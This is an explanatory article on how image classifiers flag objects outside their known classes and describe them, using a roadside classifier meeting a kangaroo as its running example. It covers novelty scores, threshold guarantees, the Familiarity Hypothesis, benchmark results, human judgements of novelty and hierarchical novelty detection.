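# Can image classifiers tell people that an object is new and how it differs from what they know?

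## What a useful report of a new object contains

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Its builders choose the classes, collect labelled pictures of each, and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. People use classifiers to read chest X-rays, count insects in stream samples and identify objects in front of a car. Every classifier eventually receives a picture of something that isn't on its list. Research on this problem, known by names such as novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection, mostly aims at a yes-or-no answer to whether the picture fits one of the classes. A person who has to decide what to do about the object usually also wants to know what sort of thing it is, which known things it resembles and how it differs from them.

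Suppose a camera beside a country road sends its pictures to a classifier with six classes: deer, cow, dog, person, car and bicycle. Drivers, the software of self-driving cars and a road operator all act on the classifier's output. One evening a kangaroo comes into view. Any numbers given for this example are illustrative, but the problem is real, and the carmaker Volvo has run trials with kangaroos in Australia because of it.

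A *known class* is a class with labelled examples in the classifier's training data, and a *new object* is an object that belongs to no known class. The kangaroo is therefore new even if an unlabelled kangaroo appeared in the background of a training picture.

### How a fixed list forces an answer

The classifier first turns the picture into a list of numbers called *features*. A feature is a number that rises when some visual pattern that the network has learned is present, such as a patch of brown fur or the rim of a wheel. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, a conference lecture on systems that meet things outside their design, describes a network with 1,024 of them. From the features $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the classifier computes one raw score per class, the *logit*, as a weighted sum:

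$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{jk}\, z_j$$

The weight $w_{jk}$ sets how much feature $j$ counts for or against class $k$. Suppose the kangaroo has values of 2.0 for a brown-fur feature, 1.5 for an upright-ears feature and 0 for a wheel-rim feature. If the deer weights for these features are 1.3, 1.0 and −2, the deer logit is 2.6 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.1. Finally, the softmax turns the six logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all six.

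| Class | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| deer | 4.1 | 67% |
| dog | 3.0 | 22% |
| cow | 1.8 | 7% |
| person | 1.2 | 4% |
| bicycle | −1.0 | under 1% |
| car | −2.0 | under 1% |

The six probabilities must add up to 1, and there is no seventh row for "none of these", so the classifier labels the kangaroo a deer. Subtracting 3 from every logit would leave the right-hand column unchanged, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. The softmax preserves the differences between the logits but discards the overall strength of the evidence, so a high probability here doesn't indicate that the object belongs to one of the six classes.

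Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a small network that classified handwritten digits. On average, the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. A softmax over a fixed list of classes has to divide all the probability among them, however large the network is. Object detectors, which also draw a box around each object they find, have traditionally had the same restriction and can find only the kinds of object defined in their training set. Li and Xiang (2024) call this the closed-set assumption in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*.

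Dietterich's own example comes from stream ecology. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of freshwater insects, and a classifier learned to tell them apart with about 90% accuracy. But American streams hold some 1,200 species, and a net also brings up leaves and trash. In 2011 his group estimated that the system had a 20% error rate in separating new kinds from the 54 known ones, at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. He judged the classifier unusable until someone addressed this problem.

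Dietterich also points out that training on labels produces only the features needed to separate the known classes. None of the six roadside classes has a thick, heavy tail, so the network may never have formed a feature for one, and a description based only on its features would then leave the tail out. He expects much richer features from very large models that learn from nearly everything their builders can collect, but warns that what they have learned may be unreliable.

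### The flag and how researchers score it

A *novelty flag* is a yes-or-no output that indicates whether an input fits none of the known classes. A program sets the flag by comparing a novelty score with a threshold. Researchers usually evaluate the score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen new object gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

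Suppose two kangaroo pictures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three deer pictures score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The kangaroo scores higher in five of the six kangaroo–deer pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes methods easy to compare. But it doesn't account for how rare new objects are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If one in 10,000 roadside objects is new, a detector that flags 95% of new objects and wrongly flags 5% of known ones will produce about 500 false alarms for each new object it catches. The AUROC also doesn't measure how well a detector describes new objects, so a detector could score a perfect 1 even if its only output for the kangaroo was "unknown".

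### Four parts, and the decisions they serve

A *novelty report* is the flag together with a description that a person can use. For the kangaroo it would run:

1. It is new: it fits none of the six classes.
2. It is an animal.
3. It has fur like a deer, but it stands upright and has a thick tail.
4. It moves by hopping.

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) pairs every characterization of a new object with a response, so a description is useful for the action it allows. When the system cannot describe the object, it falls back on a default response, which for a self-driving car is to slow down as soon as possible. A flag that the object is new is therefore enough for the car to brake, and enough reason to save the picture and send it to a person.

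Knowing that a new object is an animal helps a driver decide what to do after braking. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *NEST* that most detectors built to notice new objects label them only as unknown, and they ask for a broader category as well. Their example is a zebra, which may move on its own, whereas a fallen tree will not. A driver can wait for an animal to leave the road, but it makes more sense to steer round a fallen tree. To name the broader category, the system needs a *taxonomy*, a hierarchy in which each class lies under a broader one, as deer lies under animal.

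A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, gives some idea of what can happen when a driving system can't tell what kind of thing is ahead. An Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which at 45 miles per hour is more than 110 metres of road, but never classified her correctly as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the board's explanation that the system kept switching her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change lost its basis for predicting her path. The board also found that the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Pedestrians were a known class for that system, so she was not a new object in the sense used here. But predicting a kangaroo's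 path also depends on knowing what kind of thing it is.

The line about fur, posture and tail lists *attributes*, nameable properties that several classes can share. When a new object shares attributes with a known class, a driver or a car can respond to it as they would to that class. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a car may react to a new object that looks like a pig as it would to a pig on the road. The differences show where such a response could be wrong, and a human helper needs them to identify the object. "An animal rather like a deer" would leave a road operator guessing among dozens of species, while "furred, upright, thick tail" would bring most people to "kangaroo" at once. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a car asks its passenger about an unfamiliar black patch ahead, and the passenger answers with a label, "tar". For a new category, Dietterich's repair is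 to collect training data and retrain the classifier. A description makes the collecting easier because pictures with the same description can be grouped before anyone names them.

A useful report of a new object includes only the details that matter for its reader's task. A driver needs to know that an animal hops because its movement affects how to steer. Liu and colleagues would have a car determine whether anything new on the road ahead is moving, and in which direction, but ignore new objects in shop windows because they make no difference to driving. The shape of the animal's ears is useless to a driver with two seconds to act, but quite useful to the person who sorts the pictures the next morning.

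### New to whom

The classifier has no class for the kangaroo, and the driver has probably recognised it already. Liu and colleagues call novelty agent-specific because an object can be new to one agent and familiar to another with different knowledge. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) informally defines novelty as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". The time matters because once engineers have retrained the classifier on labelled kangaroos, the next one is not new to it. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of programs that recognise human actions in video, adds that nobody can say concretely what is novel without first saying precisely what is known.

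Whether an object counts as new also depends on how the class list is worded. Liu and colleagues imagine a class called "animal" whose training pictures show dogs and chickens. A tiger looks like nothing in those pictures, but it can still be added to the class. If the roadside list had contained "animal" instead of deer, cow and dog, the kangaroo would have been an odd-looking member of a known class. Liu and colleagues also distinguish novelty from surprise. A cow in a road tunnel is very surprising, but it isn't new, because the classifier already has a class for cows.

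What a report has to contain depends on what the user knows that the classifier doesn't. If the classifier has never seen a kangaroo but the user knows what one is, a few well-chosen attributes are enough, because the user can supply the name and the rest of what they know about kangaroos. The report has to provide all of that information when the object is also new to the user.

### How people recognise and describe a new kind

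People make "none of the above" judgements easily. In *None of the above*, Navarro and Kemp (2017) ran four online experiments to test what these judgements are based on. In the first, 200 participants read lists of insects caught in imaginary traps, with each insect identified only by a species code such as GX12, and used a slider to rate the probability that the next insect would belong to a new species. The 29 lists covered every way of dividing up to six insects among species. On average, the rating fell by 9.2 percentage points when an insect of a species already on the list was added, and rose by 7.5 points when the added insect was of a species not yet listed. In a second experiment, with twelve insects per trap, people gave higher ratings when one species dominated the catch than when the same number of species were more evenly represented, though this effect was smaller.

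In the third experiment, about 400 participants learned nonsense names for simple drawings that varied along one dimension, then classified another drawing by pressing one of several buttons, one of them labelled "new". They chose "new" 71% of the time when the drawing was far from the nearest example and 47% when it was near. Extra examples of a distant category also made them less willing to choose "new", although hardly anyone thought the drawing belonged to that category. The extra examples had the same effect in the fourth experiment, which showed the picture of only one example and just the names of the others.

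Navarro and Kemp compared these answers with several mathematical models. The successful ones build on a formula for the probability that the next item is of a new kind, before anyone has looked at it:

$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{\theta + K\alpha}{\theta + N}$$

Here *N* is the number of items seen so far and *K* is the number of kinds among them. θ is a baseline expectation of new kinds, and α is the amount that each discovered kind adds to it. For example, if a trap holds five insects of three species, and θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability that the next insect is a new species is 2.5/6, or 42%. Another insect of a familiar species lowers the probability to 36%, while an insect of a fourth species raises it to 43%. When α is zero, a common choice in earlier models, the probability falls in both cases, which does not match the participants' ratings.

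The models that fitted best were hierarchical: they estimate parameters such as α from the items themselves instead of fixing them beforehand. In the experiment with pictures, the version that learns both α and θ had a summed squared error of 0.06, against 0.27 for the version with a fixed θ and no α. A rule that answers "new" whenever similarity to the nearest category drops below a fixed threshold failed, because it predicts the same answer however the other examples are distributed. This is a problem for classifiers, which mostly use such a rule to flag new objects. A person who had just seen five unfamiliar species would be readier to accept a sixth. This may not hold for other kinds of objects, because the first two experiments concerned insects, which people expect to come in many kinds. Navarro and Kemp suspect that where people expect few kinds in total, each discovery would make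 another seem less likely.

Their participants only moved sliders and pressed buttons, so the experiments are evidence about flagging but not about description. An older record does describe the same animal. In June 1770 James Cook's ship lay at the Endeavour River in north-eastern Australia. In *June 1770*, the National Museum of Australia's transcript of his journal, Cook reports an animal of a light mouse colour, the size and shape of a greyhound, with a long tail. He "should have taken it for a wolf or wild dog" but for its gait, since it jumped like a hare or a deer. Dog was the nearest class he knew, and the animal's movement ruled it out. In his entry for 14 July, which Paul Turnbull transcribed in 2004, Cook added that it had short fur, a head and ears something like a hare's, and hopped seven or eight feet at a time on its hind legs alone.

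Cook's companion, the naturalist Joseph Banks, had more trouble. In *Joseph Banks's Journal*, he too began by comparing the animal to a greyhound, but then gave up, writing "what to liken him to I could not tell".

When an object has no ready name, people seem to compare it to something familiar, and recent evidence suggests this can work better than listing its parts. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), participants typed phrases to make a detector find objects in pictures. They used an average of 4.3 words for novel objects and 2.7 for common ones, but the extra words did not help. For novel objects, the phrases that worked averaged 3.6 words and those that failed averaged 4.4. The successful phrases tended to be comparisons ("sled", "claw", "shoe"), while literal lists of colours and parts tended to fail. In 43% of cases, people had found no working phrase after five attempts. These descriptions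 were written for a machine, and a human listener may well get more out of a literal description.

Even comparisons with known animals were not enough to describe the kangaroo. *In Endeavour River*, a chapter of the published account of the voyage, says that the most accurate written description would be of very little use because the animal is not similar enough to any known one. It refers the reader to an engraving.

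## Flagging the object as new, and what the flag leaves out

Before anyone can describe the kangaroo, a program has to detect that it fits none of the six classes. Most methods compute a novelty score from the logits or features of a trained classifier. These inputs also limit what information a later description can use.

### Three scores

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as their baseline:

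$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_i e^{\ell_i}}$$

A low value suggests a new object. The kangaroo that the classifier took for a deer with 67% probability would score 0.67. Another option is the largest logit, again with low values suggesting novelty:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k \ell_k$$

Unlike the softmax, the maximum logit reflects the overall strength of the evidence. If all six of the kangaroo's logits dropped by 3, the maximum logit would fall from 4.1 to 1.1.

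The Mahalanobis distance bypasses the logits and works on the features. The program averages the features of the training pictures in each class, which gives a mean $\mu_k$ for class $k$. It also estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, a table of how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score of a picture with features $z$ is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that variation:

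$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

Here a high value suggests a new object.

The difference between a deer and a kangaroo is easy to follow in a smaller classifier whose deer logit depends on only four features. The numbers are illustrative. A feature's *activation* is its value for a given picture.

| Feature | Deer weight | Activation, deer | Activation, kangaroo | Added to logit, deer | Added to logit, kangaroo |
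|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown fur | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| stance on four legs | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| hooves | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| long muzzle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Deer logit** | | | | **13** | **6.15** |

With a threshold of 8, the program accepts the deer and flags the kangaroo as new, provided no other class gives the kangaroo a logit above 8. The thick tail adds nothing to the score because no feature detects it, so a kangaroo with no tail would also score 6.15.

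The Mahalanobis distance would also flag the kangaroo without taking its tail into account. Suppose the average deer has an activation of 2 on every feature, and each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The kangaroo's squared distance from the deer mean is then (0² + 1.8² + 1.5² + 1²) / 0.25, or about 26. A deer that is one standard deviation from the mean on all four features has a squared distance of only 4.

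### Setting a threshold without new objects

The threshold is harder to choose than the score, because the engineer has no pictures of the new objects it should catch. She can set it using known objects instead, by scoring 1,000 labelled pictures that weren't used in training and picking the value that 950 of them exceed. If that value is 8, about one known object in twenty will score too low and be wrongly flagged as new. But this procedure gives her no control over how many kangaroos pass as known. Researchers often report the share of new objects that pass as known at this setting, a miss rate called FPR@95.

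Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), a group based mainly at Oregon State University that included Dietterich, wanted to control the misses instead. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, they had the survey of stream insects in mind. A biologist can examine every specimen that raises an alarm, so a false alarm takes some of her time, but a foreign species that raises no alarm is counted under the wrong name.

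Their method needs two collections of pictures. The first contains only known classes. The second consists of unlabelled pictures from the field, and a share α of them show new objects. The engineer has to supply α, or at least an upper bound on it. The method then runs as follows, with high scores meaning "new":

1. Score every picture in both collections.
2. For each candidate threshold $u$, find $F_0(u)$, the share of the known-class pictures that score no higher than $u$, and $F_m(u)$, the same share for the unlabelled ones.
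3. The unlabelled collection is a mixture, so $F_m = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_a$, where $F_a$ is the share of new objects that score no higher than $u$. Solve for the unknown part:

$$F_a(u) = \frac{F_m(u) - (1-\alpha)\,F_0(u)}{\alpha}$$

4. Choose the largest $u$ for which $F_a(u)$ stays within the share of misses that the engineer will tolerate.

Suppose a roadside camera has collected 10,000 unlabelled pictures and the engineer believes that 10% of them show new objects. At some threshold, 5,450 of the 10,000 pictures score low, and so do 60% of the known-class pictures. Known objects should then account for 60% of 9,000, or 5,400, of the low scorers. The other 50 must be new objects that the threshold misses, which is 5% of the 1,000 in the collection. The engineer can make this estimate without labelling any new objects. At the same threshold, 40% of known objects score high and raise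 false alarms.

"PAC" in the title stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the system misses no more than a share $q + \varepsilon$ of new objects, where $q$ is the share that the engineer asked for and ε allows for sampling error. For this to hold, each collection must contain more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

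pictures. With $q$, ε and δ all at 5% and α at 10%, that comes to about 315,000 pictures per collection. If only 1% of the unlabelled pictures show new objects, it rises to some 35 million. Simulations in the extended version of the work, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), indicate that the formula asks for more data than the method really needs. They also confirm that small collections with few new objects often miss more than the target.

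The guarantee holds even when the underlying score is poor, but a poor score produces too many false alarms. On six standard datasets of measurements, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues found false-alarm rates from 0.06% to 85%. Rates were generally higher on two image collections, and highest on Tiny ImageNet, where the softmax score could not separate many of the 800 unfamiliar classes from the 200 known ones. Overstating α preserves the guarantee but can add many false alarms. When they set α at most one percentage point above its true value, the share of new objects detected rose by up to 4.7 points and the false-alarm rate by up to 24.6 points.

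The engineer also can't always work out α from the scores. A collection in which 10% of pictures show new objects that are easily recognised as new produces the same scores as one with 20% new objects, half of which look like ordinary known ones. She has to get her estimate from another source, such as a biologist's experience or a hand count of a sample. The guarantee also assumes that future new objects resemble those in the unlabelled collection. If the camera had recorded only emus and wombats, the guarantee would not cover kangaroos.

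### The absence of the familiar

In the worked example, the kangaroo's score was low because three deer features were weak. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the maximum logit generally detects new objects this way. On their account, the score falls mainly because familiar features are absent, and hardly at all because the network has detected anything new.

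For their first piece of evidence, they trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and tested it on all ten. Pictures of known classes activated about 10 features above a value of 1, compared with about 6 for pictures of new classes. Earlier researchers had noticed that the vector of all feature values is shorter for new objects. In the example, the deer's vector has length 4 and the kangaroo's 2.3.

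A lower count could come from the background, so Dietterich and Guyer also tested which features depend on the object itself. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dog, bird and train, and kept seven others, including cat and bus, as new. They then took pictures in which human annotators had outlined the object, blurred everything inside the outline and left the rest alone. A feature whose activation changed must respond at least partly to the object. They sorted such features by the direction of the change and by the sign of the feature's weight for the class:

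| Type | Effect of blurring on the activation | Weight for the class | Effect of blurring on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive presence | lowers it | positive | lowers it |
| negative absence | raises it | negative | lowers it |
| negative presence | lowers it | negative | raises it |
| positive absence | raises it | positive | raises it |

For a deer, fur would be a positive presence feature. A feature that activates when no legs are visible and counts against deer would be a negative absence feature. If the hypothesis is right, a new object should affect the logit through these two types of feature, much as blurring does.

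Image 838 had the lowest maximum logit of all 857 pictures of new objects. Compared with an average picture of the class the network assigned to it, weak positive presence features lowered the logit by 6.232, and negative absence features lowered it by 1.114. The other two types accounted for 0.130 and 0.050, so positive presence features produced 83% of the drop. The same type of feature was also behind nearly all the variation across the other 856 pictures. The new objects with the highest logits went undetected because they activated the familiar features more strongly than an average known object did.

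The four-way tally excludes features that blurring barely changes in pictures of the class. For example, a wheel-rim feature is inactive on deer, so if a new object's wheels lowered the deer logit, the four sums would leave out that drop. This omission probably matters little in practice, because detection accuracy rose and fell with the positive presence effect alone. Blurring also leaves the object's outline sharp, so the test can miss features that respond only to shape.

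### A prediction that time has qualified

Dietterich and Guyer derived predictions from the hypothesis and tested them. One was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance. A logit counts a feature according to its relevance to one class, whereas the shared covariance matrix weighs it by how much it varies over the entire training set. The AUROC figures agreed, often by a wide margin:

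| Known and new classes from | Maximum logit | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier new classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

Later work has reversed the ranking on larger networks. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) attributes much of the problem to the length of the feature vector. New objects tend to have short vectors, and the plain distance tends to miss those that do. *Mahalanobis++* therefore rescales every vector to length 1 before computing anything, so that the distance depends on the proportions of the features. In the example, the deer becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the kangaroo becomes (0.87, 0.09, 0.22, 0.43).

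*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 scores on eight networks that sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The rescaled Mahalanobis distance or a close variant had the lowest miss rate on six of the eight networks, though its lead over the runner-up was small.

This weakens one argument for the Familiarity Hypothesis, since the poor Mahalanobis results of 2022 now seem to be at least partly due to a flaw in how people computed the distance. It also suggests refining the hypothesis, because a rescaled score can flag an unusual mixture of familiar features even when none of them is especially weak overall. But the mixture still contains only features that the network has learned, so the new score is no better than the old one at detecting the kangaroo's tail.

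### Richer features

The features a score uses limit how well it can detect new objects. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that training on additional labelled classes would help even if those classes had nothing to do with the task. From CIFAR-100, they chose 10 classes to recognize and 10 to treat as new, and used the other 80 for auxiliary training. A network trained on only the first 10 reached an AUROC of 0.757. Adding the 80 auxiliary classes raised this to 0.886, although the score still used only the logits of the original 10.

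The auxiliary classes made some features more specialised. Under normal training, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known pictures, but after auxiliary training, five features were active on 2% or fewer. For the roadside classifier, using auxiliary classes would mean adding labelled pictures of horses, sheep and foxes, even if nobody needed the system to report them. Those animals would become known classes, but the kangaroo would still be new.

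DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 are networks that learn from huge collections of unlabelled images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2's features work very well for detecting new objects without further training, and that further training on ImageNet-1k made detection worse on three of four test sets. This is probably because the further training rewards only the distinctions between ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Mahalanobis distance was computed on DINOv3 features without class labels. It reached an average AUROC over nine tests of 0.984 with a small version of the network and 0.994 with a large one.

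Those strong results depend heavily on the choice of test. Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that when pictures of new objects come from a different collection, a detector may exploit differences between the pictures that are unrelated to class. They therefore looked for new objects within ImageNet-1k, among pictures that its original labellers had wrongly assigned to one of the 1,000 classes. One picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Annotators confirmed 655 such pictures, covering 522 classes.

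On these 655 pictures, the best of the eight classifiers had a miss rate of 64.4%. It used DINOv3 features from a network with 6.7 billion parameters, and a much smaller and older network missed 80.2%. EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight at ordinary classification, missed 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier benchmark of new classes, and 1.2% on a set of plant photographs. Its AUROC on the 655 pictures was still 0.84, so a classifier can have a respectable AUROC and miss most new objects. The pictures were chosen to be hard. Each had already misled a human labeller, so they represent the case in which a new object looks very much like a known one. Models trained on images and text together do no better without help, because their similarity scores can stay overconfident on new objects (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Raw Similarity*).

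### False flags and missed objects

If a score measures familiarity, anything that hides an object's familiar features will cause a false alarm. A deer standing behind a bush that covers its legs could easily have activations of 2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the same as the kangaroo's, and it would get the same score of 6.15. Dietterich and Guyer used their blurred pictures as an extreme version of occlusion. The AUROC for separating known objects from new ones was 0.671 when the known objects were sharp, and blurring them lowered it to 0.540, close to guessing. They did not test partial occlusion, which is more common on a road and probably lowers the AUROC less.

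Poor lighting should have the same effect, though their experiments did not vary it. If dusk reduces the activations for a deer's fur and hooves to 0.5 each and for its muzzle to 1, while its stance remains clear, the logit is 6.75 and the program flags an ordinary deer as new.

A picture can also be wrongly flagged as new because it shows two known objects. If a deer and a cow both produce a logit of 13, the softmax gives each about 50%, and a detector that flags any picture whose largest probability is below 60% would flag this one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found this pattern in ImageNet-1k photographs that show objects from several classes. Scores based on logits indicated considerably more uncertainty for these photographs than for other photographs of known objects, and separated them from photographs of new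 objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A familiar object usually keeps a new one beside it from being flagged. When a deer stands beside the kangaroo, the deer activates all the deer features, so the maximum logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. This works only if the object detector draws a box around the kangaroo, which a detector limited to its training classes may not do.

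### Whether the scores measure novelty at all

Li and colleagues go further than the Familiarity Hypothesis, arguing that a classifier trained only on known classes is unsuited to detecting new ones. Scores based on logits measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to assign, and scores based on features measure how far a picture lies from the training pictures. Neither is the probability that the object belongs to a new class, and they think better formulas cannot fix this mismatch.

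In their clearest demonstration, the researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance, used to flag the dogs as new, achieved an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The training had not rewarded the network for learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

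To find out how much of the failure comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of known and new objects, with the correct answers supplied for both, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. This shortfall suggests that the network gives some new objects nearly the same features as known ones. Li and colleagues call it irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss distinctions that a more flexible one would find.

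Another part of the error comes from features that are irrelevant to the object. When the researchers used the new objects to choose the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped detect one set of new objects made others harder to detect, so an engineer can't choose the right directions in advance without knowing which new objects will appear.

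They also examined common fixes, such as adding a class for "anything else". When they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else, it recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters or mice. Similarly, a roadside classifier whose "other" class contains suitcases and fallen branches might not recognise a kangaroo as new. In *outlier exposure*, engineers train the classifier to give uncertain predictions on a large set of unrelated pictures. This improved detection on most tests of new classes, but it reduced accuracy on known objects by more than 10% under changed conditions such as image noise, which is a problem for a camera that works at dusk. Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters doesn't solve the problem either, because that uncertainty shrinks as known examples accumulate, even if none of them is a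 kangaroo.

The argument is convincing about what the scores measure, but less so as a case against using them. An indirect measure can still be useful, as a thermometer is for spotting infection. A score's usefulness depends on whether the features happen to separate new objects from known ones, and this varies. EVA02-L detected almost all the plant photographs but missed most of the mislabelled pictures.

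### What the flag offers to a description

A program can report a little more than "unknown" because it can break the score into parts. The deer logit is 6.85 lower for the kangaroo than for the deer. The stance accounts for 3.6 of this difference, the hooves for 2.25, the muzzle for 1 and the fur for none. If the features had names, the program could report "furred like a deer, but without a deer's stance or hooves". But features in a real network have no names, and one feature may respond to a complicated combination of patterns.

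A property can go undetected either because the object lacks it or because the camera failed to see it. The deer behind the bush has hooves, but its activations are identical to the kangaroo's, so no analysis of these four numbers can separate the two cases. A truthful report could say only that no hooves were detected.

The tail is a harder problem, because a feature the network doesn't represent can't affect the score. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which researchers raised kittens among either vertical or horizontal lines only. A kitten raised among vertical lines would chase a rod held upright but ignore it when it was held sideways. Auxiliary classes and large pretrained networks make it more likely that some feature responds to a thick tail. Even then, the tail would affect the maximum logit only as evidence for or against a known class, such as deer or cow.

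Dietterich and Guyer suggest training a detector to find any part of a picture that looks interesting, whatever it shows. A region it picked out might contain something new if few of the learned features were active there. They have not tested the idea. Such a detector could draw a person's attention to the kangaroo's tail, but it could not name it.

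## Saying what broader kind of thing it is

A program can report that the kangaroo is an animal without detecting its tail. Weak hoof and stance features mark the kangaroo as new, but its fur and muzzle are still evidence for a broader class. To use that evidence, the program needs a taxonomy. A small one for the roadside classifier could look like this:

- object
  - animal: deer, cow, dog
  - vehicle: car, bicycle
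  - person

The six known classes are the *leaves* of this tree, and the class directly above another is its *parent*. The tree separates people from animals, although people are biologically animals, because a driver needs to tell them apart. In the task researchers call *hierarchical novelty detection*, a classifier must report the most specific class in the tree that includes the new object. The right answer is "new animal" for the kangaroo, "new vehicle" for a tractor and "new object" for a suitcase.

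### Accepting the general class, rejecting the specific ones

The simplest version needs only two classifiers, one general and one specific. *Beyond Novelty Detection* (Weinshall, Hermansky and colleagues, 2008) calls an event *incongruent* when the two give conflicting predictions. *Identification of novel classes in object class recognition* (Zweig, Eshar and Weinshall, 2012) applies this to pictures by assigning an object to a new class if the general classifier accepts it and the specific one rejects it. Eshar (2009) gives the example of a stranger's face, which should fit a model of the human face but no model of a known individual.

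Suppose a general network sorts roadside pictures into animal, vehicle and person, and a specific network sorts them into the six known classes. For the kangaroo, the general network gives 0.93 to animal, 0.04 to person and 0.03 to vehicle. The specific network gives 0.41 to deer, 0.22 to cow and 0.20 to dog, and divides the remaining 0.17 among car, bicycle and person. These numbers are illustrative. If a class needs at least 0.5 to be accepted, the program accepts "animal", rejects all six known classes and reports "new animal".

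Zweig and colleagues list what each combination of answers probably means:

| Specific classifier | General classifier | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| rejects | rejects | a noisy picture, or something totally new |
| rejects | accepts | a new member of a familiar general class |
| accepts | rejects | a fault in the models |
| accepts | accepts | a known class |

Engineers can use the third row to check the system for errors, because every deer is an animal. The first row should catch some of the flag's false alarms. In experiments with two object recognisers, Zweig and colleagues found that the method labelled pictures of related new classes as new, while the general classifier tended to reject noisy pictures and unrelated objects.

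A deer whose legs are behind a bush could still end up in the second row, since it shows enough fur to be classed as "animal" but too few deer features to be classed as "deer". The report "new animal" would be wrong only in calling the deer new, and a driver who acted on it would still do the right thing.

### Working down the tree

A tree with more levels needs more decisions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, developed two ways of making them. Their *top-down* method puts a small classifier at every parent class:

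1. Start at the top of the tree and compute a probability for each child class.
2. If the probabilities clearly favour one child, move down to it and repeat.
3. If they are close to an even split, stop and report a new member of the current class.
4. On reaching a leaf, report a known class.

The distance from an even split is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For $n$ children with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

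$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,\ln\frac{1/n}{p_i}$$

which is 0 for an even split and grows as one child pulls ahead. At the top of the roadside tree, the kangaroo's probabilities of 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03 give a divergence of 1.17. At "animal", the classifier compares only deer, cow and dog, so their three probabilities must add up to 1. Rescaling the earlier numbers gives 0.49, 0.27 and 0.24, and a divergence of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5 at both levels, the program moves down to "animal" and stops. A clear picture of a deer, with probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, has a divergence of 1.52 and goes on to "deer".

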